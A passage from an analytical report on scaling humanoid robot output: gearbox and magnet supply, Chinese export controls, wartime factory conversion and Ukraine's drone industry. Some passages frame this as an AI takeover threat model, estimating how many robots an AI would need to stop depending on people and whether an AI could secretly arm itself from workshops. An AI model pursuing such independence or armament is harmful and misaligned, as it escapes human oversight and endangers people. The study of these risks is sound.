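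A humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers, and the type depends on the joint. In a planetary reducer, a central gear turns several smaller gears inside a toothed ring. It can carry heavy loads, so makers use it in the thighs. In a cycloidal reducer, common in elbows, an off-centre shaft makes a lobed disc wobble inside a ring of pins. Many pins share the load, which helps the reducer survive shocks.

Strain wave reducers, also called harmonic drives, are compact enough for wrists and fingers. An oval plug spins inside a thin steel cup and presses the cup's outer teeth against a rigid ring that has slightly more teeth. If the cup has 200 teeth and the ring has 202, each full turn of the plug moves the cup by two teeth, so the joint turns at one hundredth of the motor's speed. The cup bends every time the motor turns, and a small flaw in the steel can make it crack early.

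A few companies dominate the supply of these gearboxes. McKinsey's article *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* names the Japanese companies Harmonic Drive and Nabtesco, and Leaderdrive, a Chinese newcomer. To add capacity, a supplier needs special tooling and precise measuring equipment, and then must pass long qualification tests.

Denain and Rivière are less worried about reducers. They note that reducers need accuracy in micrometres, whereas chips need it in nanometres, and that making reducers doesn't require a cleanroom. Chinese suppliers accept low margins and work close to their customers, so they can improve a design quickly. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, even without a demand shock.

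Epoch and McKinsey also disagree about which type of reducer is the bottleneck. Epoch's ceiling for strain wave reducers is twice as high as its ceiling for cycloidal ones, but McKinsey considers strain wave reducers the greater risk because cycloidal ones have more industrial uses and are easier to make in volume. Epoch's ceilings are based on current production, while McKinsey is judging how easily suppliers could increase it. Cycloidal reducers might therefore run short first, while a shortage of strain wave reducers might last longer.

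### Screws and sensors

In some joints, a rod pushes and pulls to move the limb. A planetary roller screw turns the motor's spin into this straight movement. Threaded rollers surround the central screw and spread the load over many points of contact, so a small screw can move a heavy leg. The rollers' threads have to match each other very closely. McKinsey thinks roller screws are at even greater risk of shortage than strain wave reducers, because only a few specialists make them, including the Swedish company SKF, and they have few substitutes. Ball screws are much more common, since machine tools use them, but they carry less load for their size.

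Torque sensors measure how hard a joint is twisting. The most demanding kind, the six-axis force/torque sensor, measures push in three directions and twist around three axes, so a robot can detect how firmly its hand is pressing on something. McKinsey names ATI Industrial Automation and OnRobot as suppliers. Manufacturers have to calibrate the sensors against known forces as well as machine the metal, and little of the calibration is automated so far. Car and phone makers buy too few of these sensors to have paid for bigger plants. Fingertip sensors are at an earlier stage, and come mostly from start-ups and research groups with no common design.

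Motors, which turn a robot's joints, and encoders, which measure the joints' angles, are easier to find. Electric cars have made suitable motors cheap and abundant, but McKinsey warns that many encoders on the market are not fast or steady enough for a robot that has to balance on two legs.

Suppliers have held back mainly because orders are so few. McKinsey describes a standoff in which suppliers will not build dedicated production lines for such small volumes, and robots stay expensive without those lines. Actuators account for 40% to 60% of the cost of a humanoid's parts. But the standoff can end quickly once a supplier believes in the market. One large car-parts company with no humanoid business became an important actuator supplier in less than two years. McKinsey advises companies on such moves, so it has some interest in making them sound attractive.

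### Hands, wear and a demand shock

Epoch's humanoid has fairly simple hands. Tesla is aiming for much more complicated ones, though published counts of their actuators differ. Epoch's Denain and Rivière give the current Optimus roughly 50 actuators per hand. McKinsey gives it 28 in the body and 50 in both hands together, for a total of 78, or 2.8 times as many as in the body alone. If Epoch's number is right, the total is about 128, or about 4.6 times as many as in the body alone.

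Denain and Rivière estimate that hands this complex could raise the need for reducers threefold or more. If the need tripled for every type of reducer, the ceiling would fall from 500,000 humanoids a year to about 167,000. But most of the extra reducers would be tiny ones for fingers, which existing plants may not be equipped to make. A shortage of those would limit production of robots with elaborate hands, but makers could still build robots with grippers for warehouse work and light manufacturing.

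Repairs use reducers from the same supply. If reducers lasted three years on average, today's reducer output could never keep more than 1.5 million humanoids in use. Suppose AI needed 20 million humanoids to replace the people who now keep it running, in line with Cotra's guess of tens of millions of people. Today's output could never support that many, but with enough reducers for 10 million humanoids a year, AI would have them in about two years.

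Denain and Rivière think reducer output could grow 10 to 30 times under a demand shock, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030. They expect little extra output in the first year, while suppliers install machinery. They assume that engineers and workers run the expansion without help from very capable AI or from the robots themselves. Torque sensors and roller screws would need new plants too, because building 15 million humanoids a year would take about twelve times as many of the sensors and ten times as many of the screws as the world makes now. Those increases are smaller than the one for reducers, but the industries are also small, and the sensor makers, at least, have no large related industry whose capacity they could use.

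### Magnets and the power to withhold them

Epoch's ceilings cover servo motors but not the permanent magnets inside them. The strongest type contains neodymium and praseodymium, two of the 17 metals known as rare earths. Makers often add a little dysprosium or terbium so the magnet stays strong when hot, which matters in a robot's joints.

By weight, rare earth magnets look less scarce than gearboxes. An investment blog post, *Every humanoid robot needs up to 4.5 kilos of rare earth magnets* (Mark, 2026), gives a maximum of 4.5 kg per robot, which may well be too high. China exported 58,000 tonnes of these magnets in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). At 4.5 kg each, those exports alone would supply nearly 13 million humanoids.

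China's government can stop most of the world's supply of rare-earth magnets. China mined 60% of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024, refined 91% and made 94% of the finished magnets, according to IEA's *Rare Earth Elements* (2026). In 2005 it made only about half of the magnets. New refineries in the United States and higher output in Malaysia had cut China's share of refining to 85% by 2025, according to Enlit's report on a later IEA study.

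A robot maker that is short of gearboxes can pay more, sign a long contract or finance a supplier's new machines, and the shortage should begin to ease in a year or two. None of these steps helps if the shortage comes from officials refusing an export licence, which can start in a day and last as long as the government wants.

In April 2025, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and for magnets that contain them. Exports fell sharply for two months, and some carmakers in other countries temporarily cut production or closed plants. Exports recovered after officials granted licences. McKinsey notes that Elon Musk has said magnet supply affected production of Tesla's Optimus robot. Nobody has published how many robots Tesla lost, but it was probably not many, because the company shipped at most a few hundred humanoids that year.

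China has announced two more sets of controls since then.

| Announced | What needs a licence | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Seven rare earths, and magnets containing them | In force |
| October 2025 | Five more rare earths, processing equipment and technology, and foreign goods made with Chinese rare earths | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| November 2026 | Some legged robots, powerful joints, and software and know-how for legged robots | Takes effect on 29 December 2026 |

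The October 2025 controls were by far the broadest, because they covered parts made in other countries. China suspended them for a year after a trade truce with the United States. One day before the suspension was due to end, China extended it by only two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) stresses that the suspension never covered the April 2025 licences, which apply to the additives that robot motors are most likely to need.

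### Controls on robots and joints

Governments have also begun to restrict the robots themselves. In July 2026 the American communications regulator, the FCC, added foreign-made advanced robots, including humanoids, to a list of equipment it will not authorise for sale (CAICT, *United States*, 2026). China threatened to retaliate, and could use rare earths to do so (Stan, *China threatens retaliation over the US robot ban*, 2026).

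China's own rules on robots followed on 30 November. Announcement No. 63, from the commerce ministry and the customs administration, covers four-legged robots that pass any one of several thresholds, such as weighing 80 kg with the battery, running at 20 km/h or climbing 30 cm. It exempts two-legged robots unless they can join together into a controlled machine. A joint needs a licence if its maker designed it for a controlled robot and it produces both more than 200 newton-metres of torque and more than 100 newton-metres per kilogram of its own weight. Holding 20 kg at the end of a metre-long arm takes roughly 200 newton-metres. Joints designed for an exempt humanoid appear not to need a licence.

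The rules on software and know-how are wider and apply to every kind of legged robot, including humanoids. They cover operating systems, simulators, systems for collecting data and training models, and the technology of dexterous hands, flexible joints and sensors. A foreign company could therefore still import a Chinese humanoid without a licence, but would need one for the know-how behind its hands. Unitree's shares fell by as much as 9.2%, according to *China robot export controls reach legged robots, joints and AI tools* (Stan, 2026).

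The ministry says the controls are justified because such robots have military uses, and that it will approve applications that meet the requirements (Xinhua, *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items*, 2026). How much the controls slow foreign makers will depend on how officials handle those applications.

None of these Chinese controls limits production in China, where companies already make nearly all the world's humanoids. If exports stopped, Chinese makers would have more magnets and joints available. The controls could delay an American or European robot industry by years while world output kept growing. They therefore have more effect on which countries could automate their chip plants and power stations first than on whether any country could.

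### Doing without Chinese magnets

Motor makers can try to use less of the restricted metals, replace them with other metals, or design motors that need no rare earths. Replacing them is risky when the same country supplies the substitute. After April 2025, many magnet makers began to replace the restricted metals with holmium, another rare earth. In October, China added holmium to its control list, though that control is suspended.

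Motors without rare-earth magnets already exist, and some cars use them. They are usually heavier for the same torque, which matters much more in a robot's forearm than in a factory conveyor, so wheeled robots and fixed arms could switch more easily than humanoids. After China restricted rare-earth exports in 2010, Japan's government and industry worked together on alternatives, and the IEA reports that they cut the country's rare-earth demand by 30%.

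New magnet plants outside China would be a more lasting solution, but a slow one. IEA puts the investment needed at about $60 billion over ten years, much less than the five largest technology companies spend on data centers in a single year. Equipment and expertise are bigger obstacles than money. Few companies outside China make the necessary equipment, deliveries can take several years, and some of the knowledge is missing. China banned exports of its processing technology in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Even with planned expansions, existing producers outside China would meet less than a fifth of magnet demand there in 2035. New mines alone would not fix this, since IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* projects that planned magnet production will reach only a third of mine output by then.

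Japan is one of the few other countries that make these magnets, but its factories also depend on Chinese materials. In January 2026, China tightened controls on exports to Japan of goods with military uses, and S&P Global reported fears that the effects would spread to companies trying to buy outside China.

Stockpiles are cheap by comparison. The IEA estimates that countries outside China could hold a year's worth of their exposed imports at a net operating cost of about $200 million. A year's supply would have covered the two-month export collapse in 2025 several times over, but it would run out long before new magnet plants could replace China's.

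## How fast did wartime industry convert, and what would that pace mean for robots?

If robots learned to do most factory and repair work, demand for them would jump by more than the robot industry has ever had to meet. The best-documented example of factories meeting sudden demand for complicated machines is the Second World War. According to *The Production Record*, a chapter of the US Army Air Forces' official history, American aircraft output rose 45-fold by weight between 1940 and 1944. On average, it doubled about every nine months.

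### Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run

In January 1941, Ford executives visited Consolidated Aircraft in San Diego, which made the four-engine B-24 bomber. Workers did the final assembly outdoors and fitted the main components by hand, so each plane differed slightly from the next. Consolidated hoped to make one plane a day. *Willow Run's Glory Days*, by Sherman and Shackman, describes how Ford's head of manufacturing, Charles Sorensen, spent that night in his hotel room sketching a plant that would make one an hour.

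Ford broke ground on its bomber plant at Willow Run, Michigan, on 18 April 1941. Each bomber had more than 1.2 million parts, and making them took over 30,000 dies, the shaped blocks that press sheet metal into form. Nine hundred people worked day and night to design the tooling. Production began in November 1941, but the first complete bomber did not leave the line until September 1942.

Output then grew slowly. Ford's net output for 1942 was 56 planes, most of which other companies assembled from its parts. The plant made 31 planes in January 1943 and 190 in June. The government kept changing the bomber, and every change meant altering an assembly line that Ford had built for a fixed design. Workers could not find housing, and in one month Ford hired 2,900 people and lost 3,100. In September 1943, the army's procurement staff suggested that the government take over management of the plant.

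Willow Run reached Sorensen's target in the spring of 1944, three years after groundbreaking. The Henry Ford museum's *Willow Run Bomber Plant* gives a rate of 453 bombers in 468 working hours that April, but *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, another chapter of the official history, puts the peak at 428 in August. By the end of the war, Ford had made about 6,800 complete bombers and 1,893 kits for other plants to assemble. It was preparing to make 650 planes a month when the government cut the order because the war against Japan required a newer bomber.

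American aircraft assembly plants took an average of 18 months from the start of construction to the first acceptable plane, and 31 months to reach full operation. Willow Run finished its first bomber in 17 months but took about 36 to reach its target production rate.

### What had to be in place beforehand

At Willow Run, a car company took up new work in a new factory rather than converting an existing car plant. Ford brought experienced managers, toolmakers and a method of mass production. Consolidated supplied the design of a bomber that was already flying, but the drawings were incomplete and Ford had to redo them.

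Counting from the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 makes the wider industry's expansion look faster than it was, because that growth had also started well before the United States entered the war. Britain and France began ordering American planes in 1938, and their orders roughly quadrupled American capacity to make aircraft engines. *Expansion of Aircraft Production* estimates that this early money brought peak production forward by as much as a year. Even so, none of the new combat-plane factories authorised since June 1940 had finished a plane by the time of the attack.

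Like those early foreign orders, today's humanoid boom could pay for assembly lines before the robots can do much useful work. If demand jumped in 2028, makers would already be building tens or hundreds of thousands of robots a year, with suppliers who know the product.

Car companies converted more of their equipment than they had said they could. In the debates of 1940 and 1941, they said only 10% to 15% of their machine tools could make munitions. By June 1942, about 66% of the tools were doing war work, though much of it was on trucks and other vehicles, which are more like cars than bombers are. Converting a car-engine factory to full production of aircraft engines took about 23 months, as long as building a new engine plant, because the special machinery took that long to make.

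### Epoch's growth multipliers

Denain and Rivière used wartime records to estimate how much a demand shock speeds up production. They calculated the yearly multiplier for output before and after the shock. A multiplier of 2 means that output doubled in a year. The last two columns are simple calculations from their figures.

| Product | Yearly multiplier before | Yearly multiplier after | After ÷ before | Doubling time after |
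|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet tanks | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 | 13 months |
| US tanks | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 | 6 months |
| US fighters | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 8 months |
| US synthetic rubber | about 1.0 | 4.65 | about 4.7 | 5 months |

Denain and Rivière conclude that shocks speed up growth by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases. Tanks and fighters are at the two ends of this range. Rubber is far outside it because the United States had almost no synthetic rubber industry before the war, so even a small plant would have multiplied output. The government paid to build that industry, and it still took four years.

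The range of 1.4 to 2.2 applies to the yearly growth multiplier, so the change is larger than it sounds. Fighter output went from growing 25% a year to growing 180% a year, which raised its multiplier from 1.25 to 2.8. Output of four-legged robots now doubles every ten months, a yearly multiplier of 2.3. Raising that by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 would give a multiplier of 3.2 to about 5, or a doubling every five to seven months. Denain and Rivière round this to five to eight months, and give 10 to 16 months for mature types such as robot arms.

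Three cases are weak evidence for a range, and the ratio depends heavily on how fast each industry was already growing. American tank output had been more than doubling every year before the shock, while fighter output was growing slowly. The growth rates after the shock may be a better guide. Output of all four products at least nearly doubled every year, and none doubled in much less than five months.

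### A billion robots from car plants?

Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, made a much bolder estimate. Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, assumed that robots could truly replace people in many physical jobs and then compared robots with cars by weight:

- The world makes about 90 million cars a year. At 1,500 kg each, they weigh 135 billion kg.
- A humanoid weighs about 80 kg, so the same weight would make about 1.7 billion robots.
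- If converted plants were half as efficient, they would make about 840 million robots a year, which Todd rounds to a billion.

He thinks the conversion might take less than five years, because car companies switched to making planes and tanks within a few years during the war. He presents this as an order-of-magnitude estimate and asks readers who know manufacturing to correct it.

Todd expects buyers for so many robots because he expects robots to become cheap. He uses a learning curve, in which unit cost falls by a steady percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Solar power became about 20% cheaper with each doubling, and Todd applies the same rate to a robot that costs $100,000. Ten doublings, which would increase cumulative production roughly a thousandfold, would cut its cost to $100,000 × 0.8¹⁰, or about $11,000. Since a humanoid contains about a tenth as much material as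 a car, he thinks the cost might eventually fall to around $2,000, even after doubling his estimate to allow for difficult parts.

Wartime costs mostly fell more slowly than that. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer studied American military production, where battlefield needs largely set demand, in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (2020). In their data on aircraft, ships and vehicles, the labour needed per unit fell by about 20% with each doubling of cumulative output. But across 523 military products, total unit cost fell by only about 7% per doubling. At that rate, ten doublings would cut the cost of a $100,000 robot to about $50,000.

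The 7% figure may be too pessimistic for robots. Wartime contracts gave firms little reason to cut costs, and buyers put speed first. Many of the products were also much simpler than aircraft, and the rates varied widely between products. But Lafond and colleagues attribute about half of the fall in costs to the passage of time rather than to experience, and a very fast expansion would leave less time for that half of the fall to happen. AgiBot's steady revenue per robot also doesn't yet show a steep fall in prices.

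Weight is also a poor measure of how hard a machine is to make. A reader of Todd's newsletter objected that electric cars are fairly simple, while robots need many small joints that move precisely. The reader said that makers still build comparable machines, such as surgical robots, largely by hand. The reader added that each humanoid would need testing and calibration, and that a big factory needs several tiers of suppliers around it. They expected the move from laboratory to mass production to take 20 years.

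Gearboxes, also called reducers, show why this objection matters. Under Todd's assumptions, the capacity that now makes one car would make about nine robots, which would need roughly 190 to 375 precision reducers at 20 to 40 each. A billion humanoids would need about 2,000 times as many planetary reducers as the world makes now, but Denain and Rivière consider a 10- to 30-fold increase in reducer output plausible by 2030.

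Floor space gives another check on Todd's estimate. From the plans for RoboFab, a humanoid factory run by the American company Agility Robotics, Denain and Rivière estimate that a mature plant could make about 0.09 humanoids per square foot each year, compared with about 0.1 cars per square foot at car factories. At these rates, the plants that make 90 million cars a year could make about 80 million humanoids, a tenth of Todd's figure. The humanoid estimate relies on RoboFab's target of 10,000 robots a year, but the factory now makes only 150 to 500.

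Todd accepts that an unexpected part could become the bottleneck and that growth would probably take much longer without the car plants. If output doubled every year, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take about 17 years.

### Building and refitting robot factories

Denain and Rivière think a new robot factory in China could start production in six to nine months if money were not a constraint. They estimate that it usually takes 10 to 12 months there. Tesla's car plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. In most Western countries, a comparable project takes two years or more.

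Refitting car plants to make humanoids could save Western companies a lot of time. Denain and Rivière estimate that a refit would take 6 to 10 months, and cite a Ford plant in Louisville, Kentucky, that switched from petrol to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months. But that plant was still making cars, and switching to humanoids would be a bigger step. Special machinery can also take longer than the building, as it did for the wartime engine plants that needed 23 months. Final assembly of robots might need little such machinery, but making their gearboxes would need a lot.

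The robot factories would not have to be enormous by historical standards. Denain and Rivière calculate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of floor space, 40,000 construction workers and 40,000 to 120,000 factory staff. The American aircraft industry added about 162 million square feet between January 1940 and December 1943, and the Willow Run bomber plant alone employed more than 42,000 people at the end of 1943. Denain and Rivière's figures exclude suppliers, which would also have to expand.

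### Wartime command and commercial demand

In wartime, the American government could make companies do things that high demand alone might not. It stopped production of passenger cars and light trucks after 31 January 1942, which freed workers, steel and machine tools. It also paid for 89% of the investment in aircraft plants, so companies risked little of their own money on factories they might not need after the war.

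Before the government took these steps, manufacturers held back even though it badly wanted planes. In the summer of 1940, aircraft makers refused to sign contracts under a new limit on profits and asked for faster tax write-offs on new plants. The government ordered only 343 combat aircraft in about 100 days. Car companies resisted because their ordinary business was booming, and none would convert its factories and give up its market position unless its rivals did the same. The government ended up building new plants for them.

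Car makers would probably face the same problem in a robot boom. As some plants switched to robots, cars would become scarcer and more expensive, giving the remaining plants a reason to keep making them. Todd's billion robots a year would require nearly the whole world's car industry to convert, which would happen only with government orders or far higher profits from robots than from cars.

Commercial demand would also have advantages. Todd estimates that a robot could eventually cost less than a dollar an hour to run, so buyers might spend more on robots than governments spent on tanks. That demand could also last, whereas wartime production fell sharply once the military no longer needed it, as companies knew it would. A firm that expects to sell robots for decades has a better reason to invest in gearbox machinery that takes years to pay for itself.

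Robot makers could also freeze a design more easily than Ford could, because no enemy would force them to change it. Many improvements would come through software, which needs no new dies. But a company that froze its hardware too early might fill a large plant with tooling for robot hands that wear out within months.

Denain and Rivière do not know whether the wartime cases are too optimistic or too pessimistic for robots. Where the robots are made could matter a great deal. Chinese companies already make nearly all the world's humanoids, and the Chinese government is more willing than most to direct industry in peacetime. A shock in China could therefore combine commercial demand with some of the powers governments used during the war.

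### A demand shock at the end of 2027

Denain and Rivière apply their multipliers to a scenario in which robots suddenly become very useful at the end of 2027. They assume that growth in humanoid output slows before then to a doubling every nine months, and that makers are producing about 200,000 a year by that point. Shipments in the third quarter of 2026 were running at about 64,000 a year, so they would need to roughly triple in a little over a year, which is slower than their recent growth.

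Output that doubles every nine months grows 2.5-fold a year. If the shock multiplied that yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2 for three years, output would reach roughly 9 to 34 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Denain and Rivière give the range as 10 to 30 million.

They then lower these figures because companies would spend much of 2028 building factories and expanding the supply of reducers, leaving only about two years of rapid growth.

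| Humanoids a year by the end of 2030 | Denain and Rivière's judgement |
|---|---|
| 1.5 to 3 million | Clearly achievable |
| 5 to 10 million | Plausible if reducer supply grows fast and new factories open on time |
| Over 15 million | Would need unusually good luck, and probably simple hands |

These are yearly rates at the end of 2030, so fewer robots would be in use at first. If robots lasted three years, making a steady 3 million a year would never put more than 9 million in use, less than half of the 20 million AI might need to replace the people who keep it running.

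Like their reducer estimate, the scenario leaves out robots that help build more robots and superhuman AI that plans the work. Both would probably speed up the expansion, although Denain and Rivière expect robot labour to matter only after companies have deployed many capable machines. Todd guesses that superintelligent AI could speed up an expansion by two to ten times, but he does not derive this from any past case.

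The wartime record suggests that better planning would help most where managers are scarce. The five leading airframe companies grew from an average of 3,500 employees at the end of 1938 to more than 100,000 five years later. A study cited in *The Production Record* found that the time needed to build up management was one of the main limits on how fast they expanded. AI that could schedule parts, redesign tooling and train workers could relieve that shortage of managers. It would be less able to shorten the wait for special machinery, unless it could also speed up the factories that make the machines.

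## What does drone production in the Russia–Ukraine war show?

The war in Ukraine is a more recent example of industry meeting sudden demand, and the product is a kind of robot. Since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, both countries have gone from making small numbers of military drones to making millions a year.

Most of these are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers while watching live video through a headset. They usually have four propellers, and they typically carry explosives and crash into their targets. Just Security's *How Ukraine Became a Drone Superpower* gives a price of $300 to $400 each. Long-range drones look more like small aeroplanes and can fly hundreds of kilometres. Russia's main type is based on the Iranian Shahed and costs up to $50,000.

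### Output from 2022 to 2026

Officials and journalists often mix up plans, capacity, contracts, deliveries and production. Powers (2026), in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, reports that the ministry's purchasing agency had ordered 5.5 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025, and that deliveries had grown to almost 3.7 times their earlier level. Neither number measures production, and growth to 3.7 times the earlier level is a rise of 270%, not the 370% in the title. According to the Ukrainian news site h.ua, the delivery figure covers only FPV drones.

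The table labels each figure by what it measures. A dash marks a year without a usable figure.

| Year | Ukraine, all drones | Ukraine, FPV | Russia, FPV | Russia, long-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | – | 3,000–5,000 made | – | – |
| 2023 | 800,000 made | – | – | – |
| 2024 | 2.2 million made | 1.2 million delivered | – | – |
| 2025 | at least 4 million made | 3 million delivered | about 4 million made | 54,000 launched |
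| 2026 | 7 million planned | capacity for over 8 million | 7.3 million planned | 10,000 a month made |

The Ukrainian totals come from Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (2026). The delivery figures come from Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine on track to receive total of 3 million FPV drones* (2025). The defence minister expected deliveries to reach 3 million by the end of 2025, nearly 2.5 times as many as in 2024. *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reports that in June 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky forecast a higher total of 10 million drones for the year, and that in July he said Ukraine already made 10 million annually. TechRadar expects only 5 or 6 million.

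Ukraine also makes long-range drones, but in much smaller numbers. In August 2026 it averaged about 300 a day, or 110,000 a year, and Zelensky wanted 1,000 a day (Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026)).

Most of the Russian figures come from Ukrainian officials, who have reasons to stress the threat. Kyiv Post's *Russia Plans 7.3 Million FPV Drones in 2026, Syrsky Warns* (2026) attributes the 7.3 million figure to Ukraine's top commander. The general staff told RBC-Ukraine (2026) that this was 3 million more than in 2025, which implies about 4 million that year. But TechRadar cites Ukrainian intelligence estimates of 1.2 to 1.8 million Russian drones a year, so the FPV figures could be two or three times too high.

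The long-range figure is easier to check. Ukrainian military intelligence's count of 10,000 a month includes decoys and reconnaissance drones, and about 6,000 of them are strike drones, according to NV's *Russia's missile stockpile steady at pre-autumn levels despite wave of strikes* (2026). In *Ukraine's Defence Forces have neutralized over 400,000 russian drones* (2026), the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine reports more than 35,000 hits on Shahed-type drones from January to late October, or about 3,600 a month, which is consistent with the intelligence figure. The ministry's count of 125,000 hits on multirotor drones is a poor guide to FPV output, because most FPV drones crash, lose their signal or reach a target without being shot down.

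These are the growth rates the table implies:

| Series | Yearly multiplier | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, all drones, 2023 to 2024 | 2.75 | 8 months |
| Ukraine, all drones, 2024 to 2025 | 1.8 | 14 months |
| Ukraine, FPV deliveries, 2024 to 2025 | 2.5 | 9 months |
| Ukraine, all drones, 2025 to 2026, if it makes 7 million | 1.75 | 15 months |
| Ukraine, all drones, 2025 to 2026, if it makes 10 million | 2.5 | 9 months |
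| Russia, FPV plan, 2025 to 2026 | 1.7 | 16 months |

Ukraine's FPV output doubled about every four months between 2022 and 2025, but it started from almost nothing. Growth in total output from 2023 to 2025 is a better guide, because Ukraine had a drone industry by then. Total output grew fivefold in those two years, doubling about every ten months. That rate is between the wartime rates for American fighters and Soviet tanks.

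Counting drones also makes the industry's growth look faster than it was. *Game of drones* (2025), from the Polish research institute OSW, reports that the value of aircraft sold by Ukrainian makers, nearly all of it from drones, rose 1.8-fold in 2024, while the number of drones rose 2.75-fold. The average drone therefore became about a third cheaper, probably in part because a larger share were small FPV models. The makers' revenue rose more than the value of aircraft sold, about 2.3-fold, but still less than the number of drones.

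### Epoch's much lower growth rate

Denain and Rivière list drones among their demand shocks, with a yearly multiplier that rises from 1.11 before the war to 1.32 after it. A multiplier of 1.32 means doubling every 30 months, far slower than Ukraine's rate. The implied speed-up, 1.32 ÷ 1.11, is about 1.2, below their own range of 1.4 to 2.2.

They label the figures as world FPV production, probably by mistake. They also write that FPV output grew from artisan workshops to over 2 million a year. If output multiplied by 1.32 each year, it would take more than 21 years to grow from 5,000 to 2 million. The 1.32 multiplier is much closer to the 1.29 implied by their 33-month doubling time for all drones, including consumer models.

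On that trend, world output rose from about 7.5 million drones in 2022 to 16 million in 2025. If Epoch's total includes Ukraine's 4 million and Russia's supposed 4 million, those drones would account for nearly all of the increase. A steep rise in two countries would then appear as modest growth in the world total.

Ukraine's multiplier of about 2.2 is therefore a better guide than 1.32 to how fast output of a newly useful machine can grow. The 2.2 figure cannot be converted into a speed-up, because Ukraine had too little prewar FPV production to compare it with. Denain and Rivière's other case from this war is artillery shell production in the United States and the European Union, which went from flat to growing 1.7-fold a year. Those economies are far richer than Ukraine's, but they were not fighting for survival, and shells require heavy presses and explosives plants.

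### How workshops made millions of drones

A few people can assemble an FPV drone on a table, so production does not need a plant like Willow Run. The parts are a frame, four motors, a battery, a camera, a radio and a circuit board, all of which hobbyists were already buying before the war. Early in the invasion, Ukraine's army had too few drones, so volunteers raised money and built them, many in home workshops. OSW counts 41 new companies in the aircraft industry in 2022, 132 in 2023 and 183 in 2024.

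Ukraine has more than 500 drone makers, according to Just Security, and 40 to 50 of them lead the market. Spreading production across so many sites makes it hard for Russian missiles to destroy, but also leads to uneven quality and many different designs. Ukraine's drone forces alone use more than 250 models.

Drone designs change quickly because engineers work alongside combat units and can send back a modified drone within weeks. This speed matters because a new jamming technique can make a design useless in a month. But some brigades rework up to half of the drones they receive before using them, so soldiers do part of the manufacturing at the front, unpaid.

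The government contributes mainly by buying the drones. It contracted for 1.6 million in 2024. In 2025 it opened an online marketplace where brigades order directly from approved makers, and the marketplace has since supplied 20% of the purchasing agency's drones, according to Ukrinform's *DOT-Chain Defence забезпечує постачання 20% безпілотників від Агенції оборонних закупівель* (2026). However, OSW reports that government certification rules introduced in December 2024 delayed urgently needed deliveries.

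By January 2026, Ukrainian firms could make more than 8 million FPV drones a year, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026). The army received about 3 million in 2025. Money and orders therefore seem to have limited output more than workshop space did.

Russia's long-range drones are heavier and more complicated, and they do come from large factories. Most production is in a special economic zone in Tatarstan, where the state has expanded assembly lines and plants that mould airframes. UNITED24 Media's *How Did Russia Go From Testing Jet Drones to Producing 3,000* reports that Russia took about two and a half years to go from testing jet-powered drones to making 3,000 a month. Even if Russia made 10,000 long-range drones a month, that would be only about one for every 60 FPV drones it plans to make.

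Ukraine's experience also weakens Lee's argument that an AI could not arm itself for a global war from small, scattered workshops. OSW attributes 70% to 80% of Russian casualties to drones, which have forced both sides to pull tanks and artillery several kilometres back from the front. But Ukraine's workshops can import parts openly, and they have a government to pay them and an army to launch the drones and hold territory. An AI working in secret would lack these advantages.

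### Chinese parts

Ukrainian workshops could expand so quickly because Chinese factories already made the parts in bulk. Nearly 97% of Ukrainian producers named China as a main source of imports, according to FDD (2025), an American think tank. By value, 89% of Ukraine's drone-related imports came from China in the first half of 2024, down from 97% in the first year of the war.

Ukrainian production has replaced imports of simple parts first. A study summarised by Militarnyi found that 85% of frames and housings were Ukrainian, as were 50% to 70% of communication and control parts. The Ukrainian share was at most 25% for motors, thermal cameras and the circuit boards that keep a drone stable.

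DroneXL (2026) reports that the Ukrainian company Motor-G makes 200,000 motors a month and supplies 17% of the domestic market, while other local firms supply about 10%. The whole market is therefore about 1.2 million motors a month, enough for 3.5 million four-motor drones a year, close to the official output for 2025. Making 10 million drones would take about 40 million motors, nearly 17 times Motor-G's yearly output.

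Motor-G started by paying Chinese manufacturers $10,000 for production know-how, a sum that could not buy the skills of a TSMC technician. Ukraine still depends on China when it makes its own motors, because they need permanent magnets. RUSI (2025), a British defence institute, reports that China is limiting Ukraine's access to those too.

In December 2024 China began to restrict or halt shipments of motors, batteries and flight controllers to American and European companies. Zelensky said in May 2025 that China had stopped supplying drones to Ukraine and the EU, but OSW found no sign of this in customs data. Many Chinese goods reach Ukraine through other countries. Poland's drone exports to Ukraine rose from €139 million in 2023 to €482 million in 2024. Despite the restrictions, Ukraine's drone output nearly doubled in 2025.

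Ukraine has reduced its dependence on Chinese parts since then. In June 2026 manufacturers said up to 40% of their parts could still be Chinese, depending on the company (RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's arms makers reveal the defense sector's most critical shortage* (2026)). By August Ukraine had reportedly obtained an EU exemption to buy Chinese components (CNA's *Europe's race to arm Ukraine exposes how hard it is to build* (2026)).

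Russian drones also contain many Chinese parts. Both countries therefore expanded production while relying on China, which made trade harder but never stopped it. Their experience doesn't show how fast a country could expand production after a complete cut-off, which is the risk for humanoid makers outside China.

### From drones to working robots

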